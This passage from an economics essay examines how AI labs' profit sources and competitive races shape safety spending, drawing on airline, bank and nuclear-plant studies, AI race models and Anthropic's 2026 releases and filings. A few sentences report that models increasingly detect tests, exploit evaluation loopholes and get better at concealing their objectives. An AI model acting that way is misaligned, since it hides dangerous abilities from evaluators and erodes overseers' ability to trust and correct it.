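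### Leaders who want more than profit

Managers have aims besides profit. Askell and colleagues regarded the purely profit-seeking company as an implausible worst case, and warned that describing companies this way could help make it true. They thought motives other than profit nearly always favour caution.

Under the rule, a lab spends substantially more on safety if its leaders care even a little about harm to society. If they give the $5,000 billion of harm to society just 1% of the weight they give to their own company's losses, a company with $100 billion at stake raises its spending from $1.8 billion to $2.6 billion. With a weight of 10%, it spends $5.4 billion, which is close to what a company would spend if it stood to lose $600 billion itself. So differences in how much leaders care about harm to society could easily affect safety spending more than differences in profit sources.

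Askell and colleagues were probably too optimistic about the direction in which motives other than profit push a company. A founder may want to build the most powerful AI first out of ambition, or because they sincerely believe the world will be safer if rivals don't get there first. Either motive makes the founder more reluctant to delay than the lost profit alone would. Shareholders and boards also limit how much profit a leader can give up, and an unusually cautious leader may have to persuade them again each year.

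### From 2019 to 2026

Drug companies also benefit from being first, but they generally do not compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues thought that regulators, courts and customers had made older industries bear more of the cost of their failures. AI companies faced little of this pressure, so competition could push them to do less safety work than they would have preferred. When one lab hurries, the others lose more by delaying. Models of technology races describe this mechanism in more detail.

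Their remedy was cooperation, and OpenAI's summary of the argument, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), listed conditions that make it easier. Companies cooperate more readily if they trust each other, gain a lot from shared safety, and would all be hurt by a failure. It also helps if a company loses little when a rival cheats and gains little by cheating itself. For example, when the European Union restricted lead in electronics, manufacturers had to change their solder to sell there, so a rival that kept using lead posed little threat. In the rule, a common standard lowers d, the delay cost, for every lab at once.

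*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) extends this argument from companies to governments. It describes countries as free riders, which benefit when other countries restrict dangerous AI but would rather stay free to develop it themselves. This is a reason to doubt that regulation will produce the safety investment that markets do not. A government that fears losing its leading lab to a foreign competitor has reason to keep legal safety requirements low.

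Meanwhile, companies have made more public promises. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework, which sets out how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. Customers and journalists can check a lab's conduct against its published framework, which should make cheating easier to detect and so reduce the margin needed to keep the lab honest.

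But models have become harder to check. Bengio and colleagues reported that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release. In Shapiro's formula, this raises γ, the chance that buyers miss the true quality. It probably also lowers k, since a billion dollars of testing finds fewer of a model's problems.

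## What airlines, banks and nuclear plants show

Frontier labs are too few and too new for anyone to have compared their profits with their accident records. Economists have made such comparisons in older industries, using decades of data on crashes, injuries, reactor faults and bank failures. Most asked whether companies that earn less take more risk. Only a few looked at whether the source of the profit matters, which is more useful for comparing labs.

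### Airlines

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) in the previous year, so that the cost of a crash could not explain a low margin. Accidents were events that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged the aircraft. The analysis controlled for flight length, experience, foreign routes, Alaskan conditions and anything that affected all airlines in a given year.

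When an airline's margin was one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher, it had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At early-1980s rates, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This is a modest effect for a large rise in profit. General progress in aircraft, training and air traffic control was lowering accident rates across the industry by about the same amount, 7%, every year. The estimate was also imprecise and, taken alone, could not quite rule out zero effect.

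Good management might make an airline both profitable and safe, without the profit causing the safety. Rose tested for this by comparing each airline with itself over time. Airlines had more accidents after less profitable years, and the estimated effect was larger and more precise than in the comparison between airlines.

The link between margins and safety also varied with airline size. The table shows how much accidents and reported incidents (dangerous events that did not lead to an accident) changed with each extra percentage point of margin. The ranges cover different versions of Rose's analysis.

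| Airlines | Departures a year | Number of airlines | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Under 75,000 | 15 | −2.0% to −2.8% | −4.1% to −8.4% |
| Medium | 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | −0.4% to −1.8% | −1.9% to −2.7% |
| Large | Over 225,000 | 6 | −0.7% to +0.2% | +0.7% to +1.4% |

The accident figures are too noisy to prove that the groups differ, but the incident figures leave little doubt that they do. Rose thought that large airlines might find it easier to raise money, so a bad year need not affect maintenance. Government inspectors might also watch them more closely and leave them less freedom to cut back. The data could not show which explanation was right, and this matters for AI. If access to money explains the difference, a lab inside Alphabet or Meta should have the same advantage over an independent one, but if inspection explains it,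 a large parent company would not make up for a lack of inspectors.

The study's main weakness is that Rose had data on accidents and incidents but no reliable data on what airlines spent on safety. Incident counts also depend on airlines reporting them, but if struggling airlines hid more of their incidents, the link with low profit would look weaker than it was. Rose also found no rise in accident risk after 1978, when the United States freed its airlines to compete on fares and routes. Competition seems to have done little harm to safety while inspections continued.

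A later study by Madsen compared the financial results of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 with each airline's own profit goal, according to BYU, Madsen's university. Airlines were safest when they did much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that results departed from the goal, in either direction, an accident became 7% less likely. Madsen doubted that managers consciously cut safety to hit a target, but the pattern fits people making many small cuts when a target is close. The finding conflicts with Rose's result for airlines in steep decline, though the two studies cover different periods and measure profit differently. If Madsen is right, a lab that narrowly misses its quarterly forecast may be a greater safety concern than one having a terrible year.

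### Workplaces

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) studied injuries to employees of US companies. Injury rates rose when companies carried more debt or their cash flow dropped, and fell when cash flow improved unexpectedly. The unexpected changes are the most informative because they make it less likely that bad management caused both the financial problems and the injuries.

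Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less. So companies probably cut safety because its benefits came later, while lenders and suppliers wanted their money now, rather than because it was a poor investment. The main limitation of this evidence here is that it covers only employees. Employers pay for many of their employees' injuries through insurance, wages and lost work, so they would have even less reason to protect people outside the company when money was short.

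### Banks with a future to protect

Banking has provided the longest test of the idea that a company with valuable future profits will take care not to lose them. Banking economists often call franchise value "charter value", after the licence a bank loses when it fails.

For most of the twentieth century, the US government insured bank deposits for a fee that did not rise with a bank's risk. Insured depositors had little reason to care what their bank did with their money, so a bank could gamble, keep the winnings and leave the insurer with the losses. Yet the system worked well for most of its first fifty years and ran into serious trouble only in the early 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) argues that rules that kept rivals out had made a banking licence too valuable to gamble with. In this account, licences lost value as competition grew,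 and banks made riskier loans and held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first.

Keeley tested this on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986, using the ratio of a bank's market value to its book value as a measure of its protected profits. Banks with higher ratios held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, whose owners could lose money if the bank failed. But bad loans both lower a bank's market value and raise its risk of failing, so they could produce some of the same pattern without any change in incentives.

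*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) sets out the theory. In its model, a bank gambles if the extra profit it expects this year exceeds the added chance of failure multiplied by the value of its future profits. If a gamble raises the chance of failure by 10 percentage points and future profits are worth $500 million, it has to add more than $50 million to be worthwhile. If competition for deposits halves the future profits, the threshold falls to $25 million. Klein and Leffler's argument about honesty is similar, but with lost customers in place of failure.

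They also found that the usual remedy, requiring banks to hold more capital, has opposing effects. It gives the owners more to lose, but capital is expensive, so the bank expects lower future profits and has less reason to protect them by being cautious. An expensive safety rule for AI labs could have the same side effect, unless labs can pass the cost on to customers.

### The case for competition

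Boyd and De Nicolò (2005) argued in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that reasoning like Keeley's overlooks the borrowers. A bank's safety depends on what its borrowers do with the money, and a bank with little competition charges them higher interest.

Suppose a business borrows $100 for a year. It can choose a safe project that returns $115 for certain or a risky one that returns $116 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. At 4% interest, the safe project leaves the owner $11 and the risky one $10.80 on average, so the owner chooses the safe project. At 10% interest, the safe project leaves $5 and the risky one $5.40 on average, so the owner chooses the risky project, and the bank bears most of the loss if it fails. In this model, competition makes banks safer because it lowers the interest rate.

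The equivalent in AI would be a customer that spends so much on tokens that it cuts costs elsewhere, perhaps by letting an AI agent work without human review. Nobody seems to have measured this. Still, high margins may make a lab more careful but its customers less careful, and Keeley's argument covers only the lab.

Later evidence on banks is mixed. Furlong and Kwan's *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (2005) looked at US banks from 1986 to 2003. In the early years, charter value was low on average but clearly restrained risk. Later it was much higher but restrained risk less. Furlong and Kwan attributed this to banks holding more capital and to supervisors and investors getting better at penalizing risky banks. On this account, charter value matters most where outside discipline is weak, as it is for AI labs.

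De Nicolò and Zotova (2022), in *Bank Risk and Bank Rents*, found the opposite of what Keeley would predict in a study of 1,136 listed banks in 25 advanced economies between 1985 and 2017. Once a bank's market value exceeded roughly the value of its assets, a higher market value predicted a greater risk of insolvency. De Nicolò (2025), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, found much the same for US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, and also found that a higher franchise value predicted less capital.

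These results do not refute the incentive itself, and De Nicolò found that it still appears in standard models of a bank. But besides secure profits, market value includes what investors pay for fast growth, which is often risky, and for the expectation that a government will rescue a large bank. So not all of Anthropic's expected valuation of nearly $2 trillion gives it a reason to be careful.

### Where a bank's profit comes from

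The evidence so far concerns how much a company earns or is worth. De Nicolò and Zotova divided banks' excess profits into four sources: efficiency, power over the price of loans, power over the price of deposits, and government guarantees. An increase in any of them raised a bank's market value. A similar breakdown would be useful for AI labs, but the study's main test of risk used market value as a whole, so it doesn't show whether profit from efficiency makes a bank safer than profit from a guarantee. In their model of the industry, greater pricing power led to more risk in the long run. De Nicolò also found that banks with more pricing power or larger guarantees had higher operating costs, which suggests that protected banks become less efficient.

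*The Deposit Franchise and the Risk-Taking Channel of Monetary Policy* (Duque Gabriel, Li and Uppal, 2025) provides a sharper test. It examines one source of bank profit, depositors who stay even when their bank pays them little interest. The European Central Bank (2025) defines the value of this deposit franchise as the present value of what a bank earns by attracting and keeping cheap, stable deposits, after costs such as branches and marketing.

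Economists measure the strength of the franchise by the deposit beta, β, the share of a change in the central bank's interest rate that a bank passes on to depositors. If the central bank's rate is r, the bank pays βr and keeps a spread of (1 − β)r. When r rises from 1% to 5%, a bank with a beta of 0.2 sees its spread grow from 0.8% to 4%. The spread at a bank with a beta of 0.8 grows only from 0.2% to 1%. In the model, a bank chooses how much extra return θ to seek from risky loans so as to maximise

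p(θ) · (θ + (1 − β)r)

where p(θ), the chance that the bank survives, falls as θ rises. A larger deposit spread means that the bank loses more if it fails, so it chooses a lower θ. A bank with a beta of 1 has no deposit franchise, and a change in r has no effect on its choice.

Unexpected changes in interest rates allow a good test because they make one source of profit more valuable at some banks than at others. Duque Gabriel and colleagues used confidential Federal Reserve data from 2015 to 2024, with close to 5 million quarterly observations of loans, and measured each bank's beta from earlier years. They compared loans that different banks made to the same company in the same quarter, which removes differences between borrowers. After unexpected rate rises, banks with low betas cut their risk significantly more than others, while banks with high betas shifted towards their riskiest assets.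 The main weakness is that risk was measured by each bank's own estimate of the chance that a borrower would default, though the result also held for loans that banks actually wrote off.

Part of the deposit franchise comes from customers who are inattentive or don't bother to move. It is therefore the closest thing in banking to a lab's profit from distribution, and the result suggests that such profits can make a company more cautious. But they can also vanish, because customers who have ignored better offers for years may still leave all at once if they become frightened. The San Francisco Fed (2024) warned that a bank's franchise adds to stability only up to a point, because depositors may run. Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth largest in the United States, failed in the spring of 2023, and the stress spread to other banks within days.

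### Nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry is the best example of companies changing how they earned money while the technology stayed the same. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. Regulated utilities had charged prices based on their costs, but the new owners had to sell electricity at wholesale market prices. Many people feared that they would neglect safety to save money.

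Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales. This comparison removes trends that affected all reactors and fixed differences between them. Hausman found fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that signal a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions at the sold reactors, and workers there received less radiation. The estimates were noisy because such events are rare, but they were all in the same direction.

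The new owners also produced more electricity. Davis and Wolfram (2012) linked deregulation and the mergers that came with it to a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service. They valued the gain at $2.5 billion a year. Hausman put the extra output at more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours, which implies a price of about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns roughly $1.5 million a day. A safety fault that closes it for a month costs the owner around $45 million in sales, before any repairs. The owner saves little on fuel during the closure because nuclear fuel is cheap.

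Hausman thought this explained the improvement. Owners who depended on the market price had a strong reason to prevent faults that would stop production, so they improved maintenance and management. Utilities that could recover their costs from customers had less reason to. If so, the way a company earns its profit can affect safety even when the equipment and the regulator stay the same. The new owners may also have been better at running reactors, since by 2012 three companies controlled a third of US nuclear capacity.

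Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, found a much smaller improvement after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods of research on unplanned shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms. The dispute is over whether safety improved, and neither side found that profit-seeking owners ran reactors less safely.

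Hausman cautioned that the result depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because otherwise an owner could keep running it and selling its output. The result also may not hold for a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has few future profits to protect and might skip repairs. Because nobody could measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, Hausman had to assume that a reactor with fewer small faults was also less likely to have a disaster.

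### What carries over to AI labs

Like a nuclear plant, a frontier lab has high fixed costs and a high margin on each unit of output, so a stoppage is expensive. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. But while an accident at a reactor shuts it down completely, a lab can often withdraw a faulty model and move customers back to the previous one, losing only the extra revenue from the newer model.

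It also matters who decides on the stoppage. Reactor owners prevented faults partly because they knew that an experienced regulator could close the plant. If a lab instead decides for itself whether an incident is serious enough to stop selling, then the more a stoppage would cost, the more reason it has to call the incident minor and keep selling.

The findings on financial strain probably apply more directly to AI labs. A lab that is short of cash must still pay for its compute, but it can postpone safety research for a year, much as an airline postpones training. Anthropic had large cash reserves in late 2026 and was not under this kind of pressure, so the evidence from airlines and workplaces mainly suggests what could happen if investors stopped funding independent labs. Even a lab with ample cash would be in the position of Hausman's plant near closure if it expected rivals to overtake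 it permanently.

How much a lab's future profits discourage it from taking risks probably depends on how secure those profits are. The bank studies suggest that profits from customers who rarely leave encourage caution, while a high market value by itself does not. If the same is true of AI, labs with strong distribution would be more cautious than labs that depend on staying ahead of competitors, but no one has tested this outside banking.

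Inspectors enforced minimum standards at airlines, reactors and large banks, so these studies mostly measured how profit affected safety above that minimum. Labs have far more freedom to choose their own level of safety, so profit could matter more for them, as it did for the small airlines, which Rose thought had more discretion than the large ones.

Nobody can yet repeat these studies on labs, because there is no agreed way to count AI accidents and no equivalent of a flight departure for calculating an accident rate. Rose's basic estimate fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance even with nearly a thousand airline accidents in the data, so a handful of incidents at five or six labs could not reveal an effect of that size. Small failures may also be a poor guide to large ones. In a reactor, small and large failures involve the same pumps and operators, but a lab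 can make its models more reliable in everyday use while they become more capable of rare and serious harm.

Insurance worked differently in each of these industries. Safer airlines may pay lower premiums, so they get part of the benefit of safety every year. Deposit insurance at a fixed fee rewarded banks for taking risks. US law has required nuclear plants to arrange cover for accidents. The required cover was about $660 million when Dubin and Rothwell (1987) wrote *Preparing for the Improbable*, but a disaster could cost far more. If no insurer checks a lab's precautions, the lab pays nothing extra for taking more risk until something goes wrong.

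## When profit comes from having the best model

A lab can charge a premium for having the best model only while it stays ahead, so delaying a release for testing shortens the time it can charge that premium. Anthropic seems to depend on this source of profit more than any other frontier lab, so its conduct is a good place to look for any effect of profit sources on safety.

### What a delay costs

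Suppose a lab's next model will be three months ahead of every rival's, and that being ahead is worth $2 billion a month. If the lab releases the model on schedule, it earns a premium of $6 billion. If testing takes six weeks longer and the rivals keep to their plans, the lab loses half its lead and $3 billion. If the rivals are also delayed by six weeks, the lab keeps its three-month lead and loses only some interest from earning the premium later.

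| Lab's delay | Rivals' delay | Lead left (months) | Premium ($bn) | Delay cost ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 weeks | None | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 2.25 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 months | None | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A real premium probably shrinks gradually as rivals get closer. If the same $6 billion premium started at $4 billion a month and fell evenly to zero over three months, a six-week delay would cost $4.5 billion, because the first weeks after release are worth the most. But a delay may also slow rivals, because they can learn from a released model, for example by training their own models on its answers.

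Only safety work that postpones a release has a delay cost. If the six weeks of tests cost $50 million in staff and compute, the $3 billion lost to the delay raises their total cost to 61 times that amount. If all safety spending were like this, a lab with $1 trillion at stake that followed the spending rule set out earlier would spend nothing on safety, instead of $6.4 billion a year. Research done alongside training and monitoring that starts after release don't cause delays. A lab that profits from its quality premium should therefore spend more freely on those than on long tests before release.

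### How long a lead lasts

Models with published weights limit how long a lab can charge a premium for having the best model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. These estimates rest on benchmark scores, and customers may find the difference larger or smaller in their own work. A closed rival can also catch up sooner than an open one.

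Because most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, its revenue is exposed to falling token prices, as Kedrosky (2026) pointed out in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*. The market's reaction to Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter gives some idea of what a weaker lead costs. Mowshowitz reported that prediction markets lowered their estimate of the company's value by about 4% when the slowdown became known. On an expected value of $1.8 trillion, that is $72 billion, more than four times the quarter's revenue. Mowshowitz thought the drop was small only because investors already knew that Anthropic's models had gone through a difficult period.

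A lab may hurry more to meet investors' expectations than to pay its bills. Anthropic could easily afford a delay, since it earned $1.1 billion of interest on its cash in the first half, more than its operating loss according to Kedrosky. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that they faced pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations.

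Having the best model may also bring a lab more than a few months of higher prices. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If each lead helps a lab build the next model faster, the first lab to automate its research might stay ahead permanently. Economists' models of AI races are mostly about winning that permanent lead.

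### The first race model

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to transform the world. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, using the winner's own s. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets nothing. A safe finish is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

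Now suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the best team leads the second by Δ. The second team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). So it overtakes whenever e·s is greater than Δ, and the most safety the leader can afford is

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With Δ = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If losing is only half as bad (e = 0.5), the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

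In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. They also found, less obviously, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other. The formula suggests this is because Δ, and therefore the leader's safety, is close to zero when two teams know they are almost level. Public rankings of AI models give labs this kind of information.

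The model assumes that labs earn nothing before the race ends, but it can be extended to include current profits. Suppose each lab has a business worth B that survives even if the lab loses the race, and the winner also gains a prize worth Π. Then e = Π/(Π + B). With Δ still at 0.3, the chance of disaster is 60% if the prize is worth three times as much as the business, and 40% if they are worth the same. If the prize is worth only a quarter as much as the business, e is 0.2 and the leader chooses complete safety.

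High current profits therefore make the race safer if the loser keeps them. A lab that earns its income from having the best model loses that income when it loses the lead, so Anthropic's B could be small even in a year of record profits, while Alphabet's is probably large.

### More labs in the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects safety. AGI here means a system that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and doom becomes more likely if AGI arrives.

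When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose ten equal labs each have a business worth $500 billion, a 10% chance of winning a $1 trillion prize, and a 30% chance of losing their business to a disaster. Allowing for the chance of disaster, each lab expects to win $70 billion from the race and lose $150 billion, so every lab would be better off if there were no race. But a lab that drops out alone gives up the $70 billion and still faces nearly the same disaster risk from the other nine.

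The model also helps explain why a company might ask for regulation that slows it down. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026) that such calls need not come from public spirit, since rules that apply to every company relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals. In the example above, a rule that ended the race would be worth $80 billion to each lab.

Current profits matter here mainly because they fund the race to AGI. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because each company can afford more safety work alongside its research. Above a critical number of companies, the extra money makes doom more likely. A profitable year for the leading labs could therefore be good or bad for safety, depending on how many serious competitors there are, and nobody knows whether the real industry is above or below that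 number.

### When labs would agree to wait

In the models above, a lab races towards a finish line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that earn profits throughout the race. Safety research steadily raises the capability level that companies can handle safely. If the leading company goes beyond that level, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

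The outcome depends on the size of that risk relative to two cutoffs, which in turn depend on profits and on the speed of safety research:

- at low risk, the companies race, and they cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown from a tie;
- at intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can last, so each company's choice depends on what it expects of the other;
- at high risk, pacing can last and racing cannot.

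Faster safety research and more patient owners both favour pacing. Starting early also helps, because once capability is far above the safe level, each further step adds less risk than the one before. Two tied companies therefore pause if they are only a little above the safe level, but race if they are well above it.

A simplified version shows what current profit does. Two tied labs each earn m a year. A lab that moves ahead earns m + g, but creates a yearly chance h of a disaster that ends everything. At a discount rate of r, staying level is worth m/r, while moving ahead is worth (m + g)/(r + h) if the rival never responds. Moving ahead pays if

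g/m > h/r

At a 10% discount rate and a 2% yearly risk, a lead has to raise profits by more than 20% to be worth the risk. The increase has to be even larger if the rival would soon catch up.

A lab's incentive to wait depends on g/m, the proportion by which a lead raises profit, so doubling both g and m doesn't change it. A lab whose customers switch to whichever model is best has a high g/m in both good and bad years. A company that sells AI inside office software may earn little more by being ahead, so it would have a better reason to wait than a lab with the same profits whose customers switch.

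But if the rival has already moved ahead, catching up recovers lost profit and adds no danger, because the risk depends on the leader. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which presents a related model, similarly finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, a company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If companies cannot see clearly whether the others have stopped, each may keep going in the hope that another will stop first. Secret internal models make this worse, because a lab can pause its public releases while continuing its research.

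### Dividing up the urge to race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a lab's different motives for speed. The model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a fixed share of compute to devote to making their models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a commercial prize Π. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, and a lab with a year's lead over two tied rivals wins it 55% of the time.

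Slower progress lowers the risk because safety knowledge has longer to build up. Gan calculated how much risk a month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. For N labs with a monthly discount rate of r, this hurdle is

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how strongly the contest rewards speed, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan set N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which gives about 8.3% a month. Impatience contributes only 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 comes from each lab counting just a third of the danger it adds, and the contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5. A rule that bound all three labs alike would accept any month that removed more than 0.25%, since nobody would lose ground.

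| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for capability research (%) | Length of period (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| No prize for speed | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab already counts all the danger it adds, removing the contest closes only another 39%. No single percentage describes the contest's share, because the contest and the labs' failure to count all the danger they add multiply each other's effects.

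These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their compute into research, so the model cannot be used to test whether the contest drives the labs. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explains less than half of the gap, averaged over both orders.

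Gan's results are clearer about current profit. In the main case, the prize is three times as large as each lab's surviving business, labs devote 50% of their compute to research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the prize only equals that business, research falls to 8% of compute and the risk to 49%. If the prize is nine times as large, research rises to the maximum of 95% and the risk to 81%. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the profits that make labs race less are those they would keep after losing.

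Gan left out what labs earn from customers during the race. Those earnings would give labs another reason to slow down, since research takes compute that they could sell. Anthropic's accounts suggest this reason was weak in early 2026, when it used only about a quarter of its compute to serve customers, even though it could charge them several times what that compute cost.

The models differ on whether one cautious lab makes others cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that competitors should slow down when one company credibly commits to do so. In Gan's model with three labs, a small slowdown by one lab leads the others to slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's surviving business. With a smaller prize, the rivals speed up. Even when one lab almost stops its research, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the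 safety benefit of a common rule.

Spending more on safety doesn't remove the incentive to race either. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% in the model, the labs increased capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk fell only to 54%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan concludes that, in the model, the accord can lower the risk without slowing anyone down.

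### Safety that customers pay for

In all these models of the race, safety takes resources or time away from competing. But much safety work also improves the product. Customers prefer an AI that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, and they will pay more for it. On this view, safety research helps a lab earn a premium for quality, so labs that compete on quality should do more of it than any others.

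Anthropic's Fable model is good evidence for this. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release, mainly because of its skill at cyberattacks. Two months later it was selling Fable, a version with guardrails, to everyone, as Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* recounts. Dataconomy reported that Anthropic told customers the safeguards passed fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model, and that outside testers had found no universal way around them in over 1,000 hours. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model off the market, the safeguards made the remaining sessions possible. But a lab with lower standards could have sold the model without safeguards, so they earned money only because Anthropic was unwilling to release it without them.

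The argument works best for failures that customers see. A business that gives a model 10,000 tasks a month will see 100 failures if the error rate is 1%. If a lab halves that rate, the business will notice within weeks and may pay for the improvement. The same business would see a failure that happens once in ten million tasks about once in 83 years. A lab that handles ten billion tasks a month would see a thousand of them, so it knows far more about rare failures than its customers do. It can't easily charge for preventing these failures, because customers can't check whether it has.

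The commercial case for preventing a catastrophe is weaker still, since most of the harm would fall on people who aren't the lab's customers. Insurance might have made labs pay regularly for rare risks, but *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline. If that happens, the lab might not recognize the risks it needs to prevent.

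Investors have not obviously rewarded caution either. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical account of Anthropic's finances and promises, a public safety grade for the company fell to 1.7 in October 2025, and the company's value then rose by more than $900 billion. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic's revenue was also growing fast, which could have raised its value even if the grade concerned investors.

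### Fable's safeguards and lost sales

Some safeguards drove customers away. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required that all traffic be stored for 30 days so it could look for new kinds of attack. Many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explained that using Fable voided this protection and that customers could not opt out. Anthropic said it would not train models on the data and would log every time an employee viewed it. A bank or hospital might still have been unable to accept the terms.

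Mowshowitz says Anthropic discussed the retention problem in its October filing. The number of sales lost because of the rule is hard to estimate, since the rule was only one of several likely causes of the weak third quarter.

The company changed course within three months. In September, it announced alongside Fable 5.1 a system that would eventually let it monitor for misuse without storing business customers' data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to pushback from businesses and noted that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. Anthropic was also trying to relax some of Fable's other safeguards because customers had complained about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

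A lab that depends on quality would be expected to act this way if customers dislike a safeguard and a rival offers nearly the same model without it. If the new system catches as much misuse as the old one, customers pushed Anthropic into finding a less burdensome way to do the same job. If it catches less, the company gave up some safety for sales. Nobody outside the company can tell which happened, and the customers who complained about retention had no particular reason to care how much misuse the new system catches.

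Another of Fable's safeguards protected Anthropic's lead. When someone used Fable 5 to develop a frontier model, the safeguard silently switched them to a less capable model. After researchers protested, Anthropic agreed to make the switch visible (Fortune, 2026). Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested the reverse policy, in which the lab with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier research and everyone else would be free to. Both policies could slow AI that improves AI, but Anthropic would have lost its lead under Howard's, whereas its own policy restricts its rivals.

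### Giving up the unilateral pause

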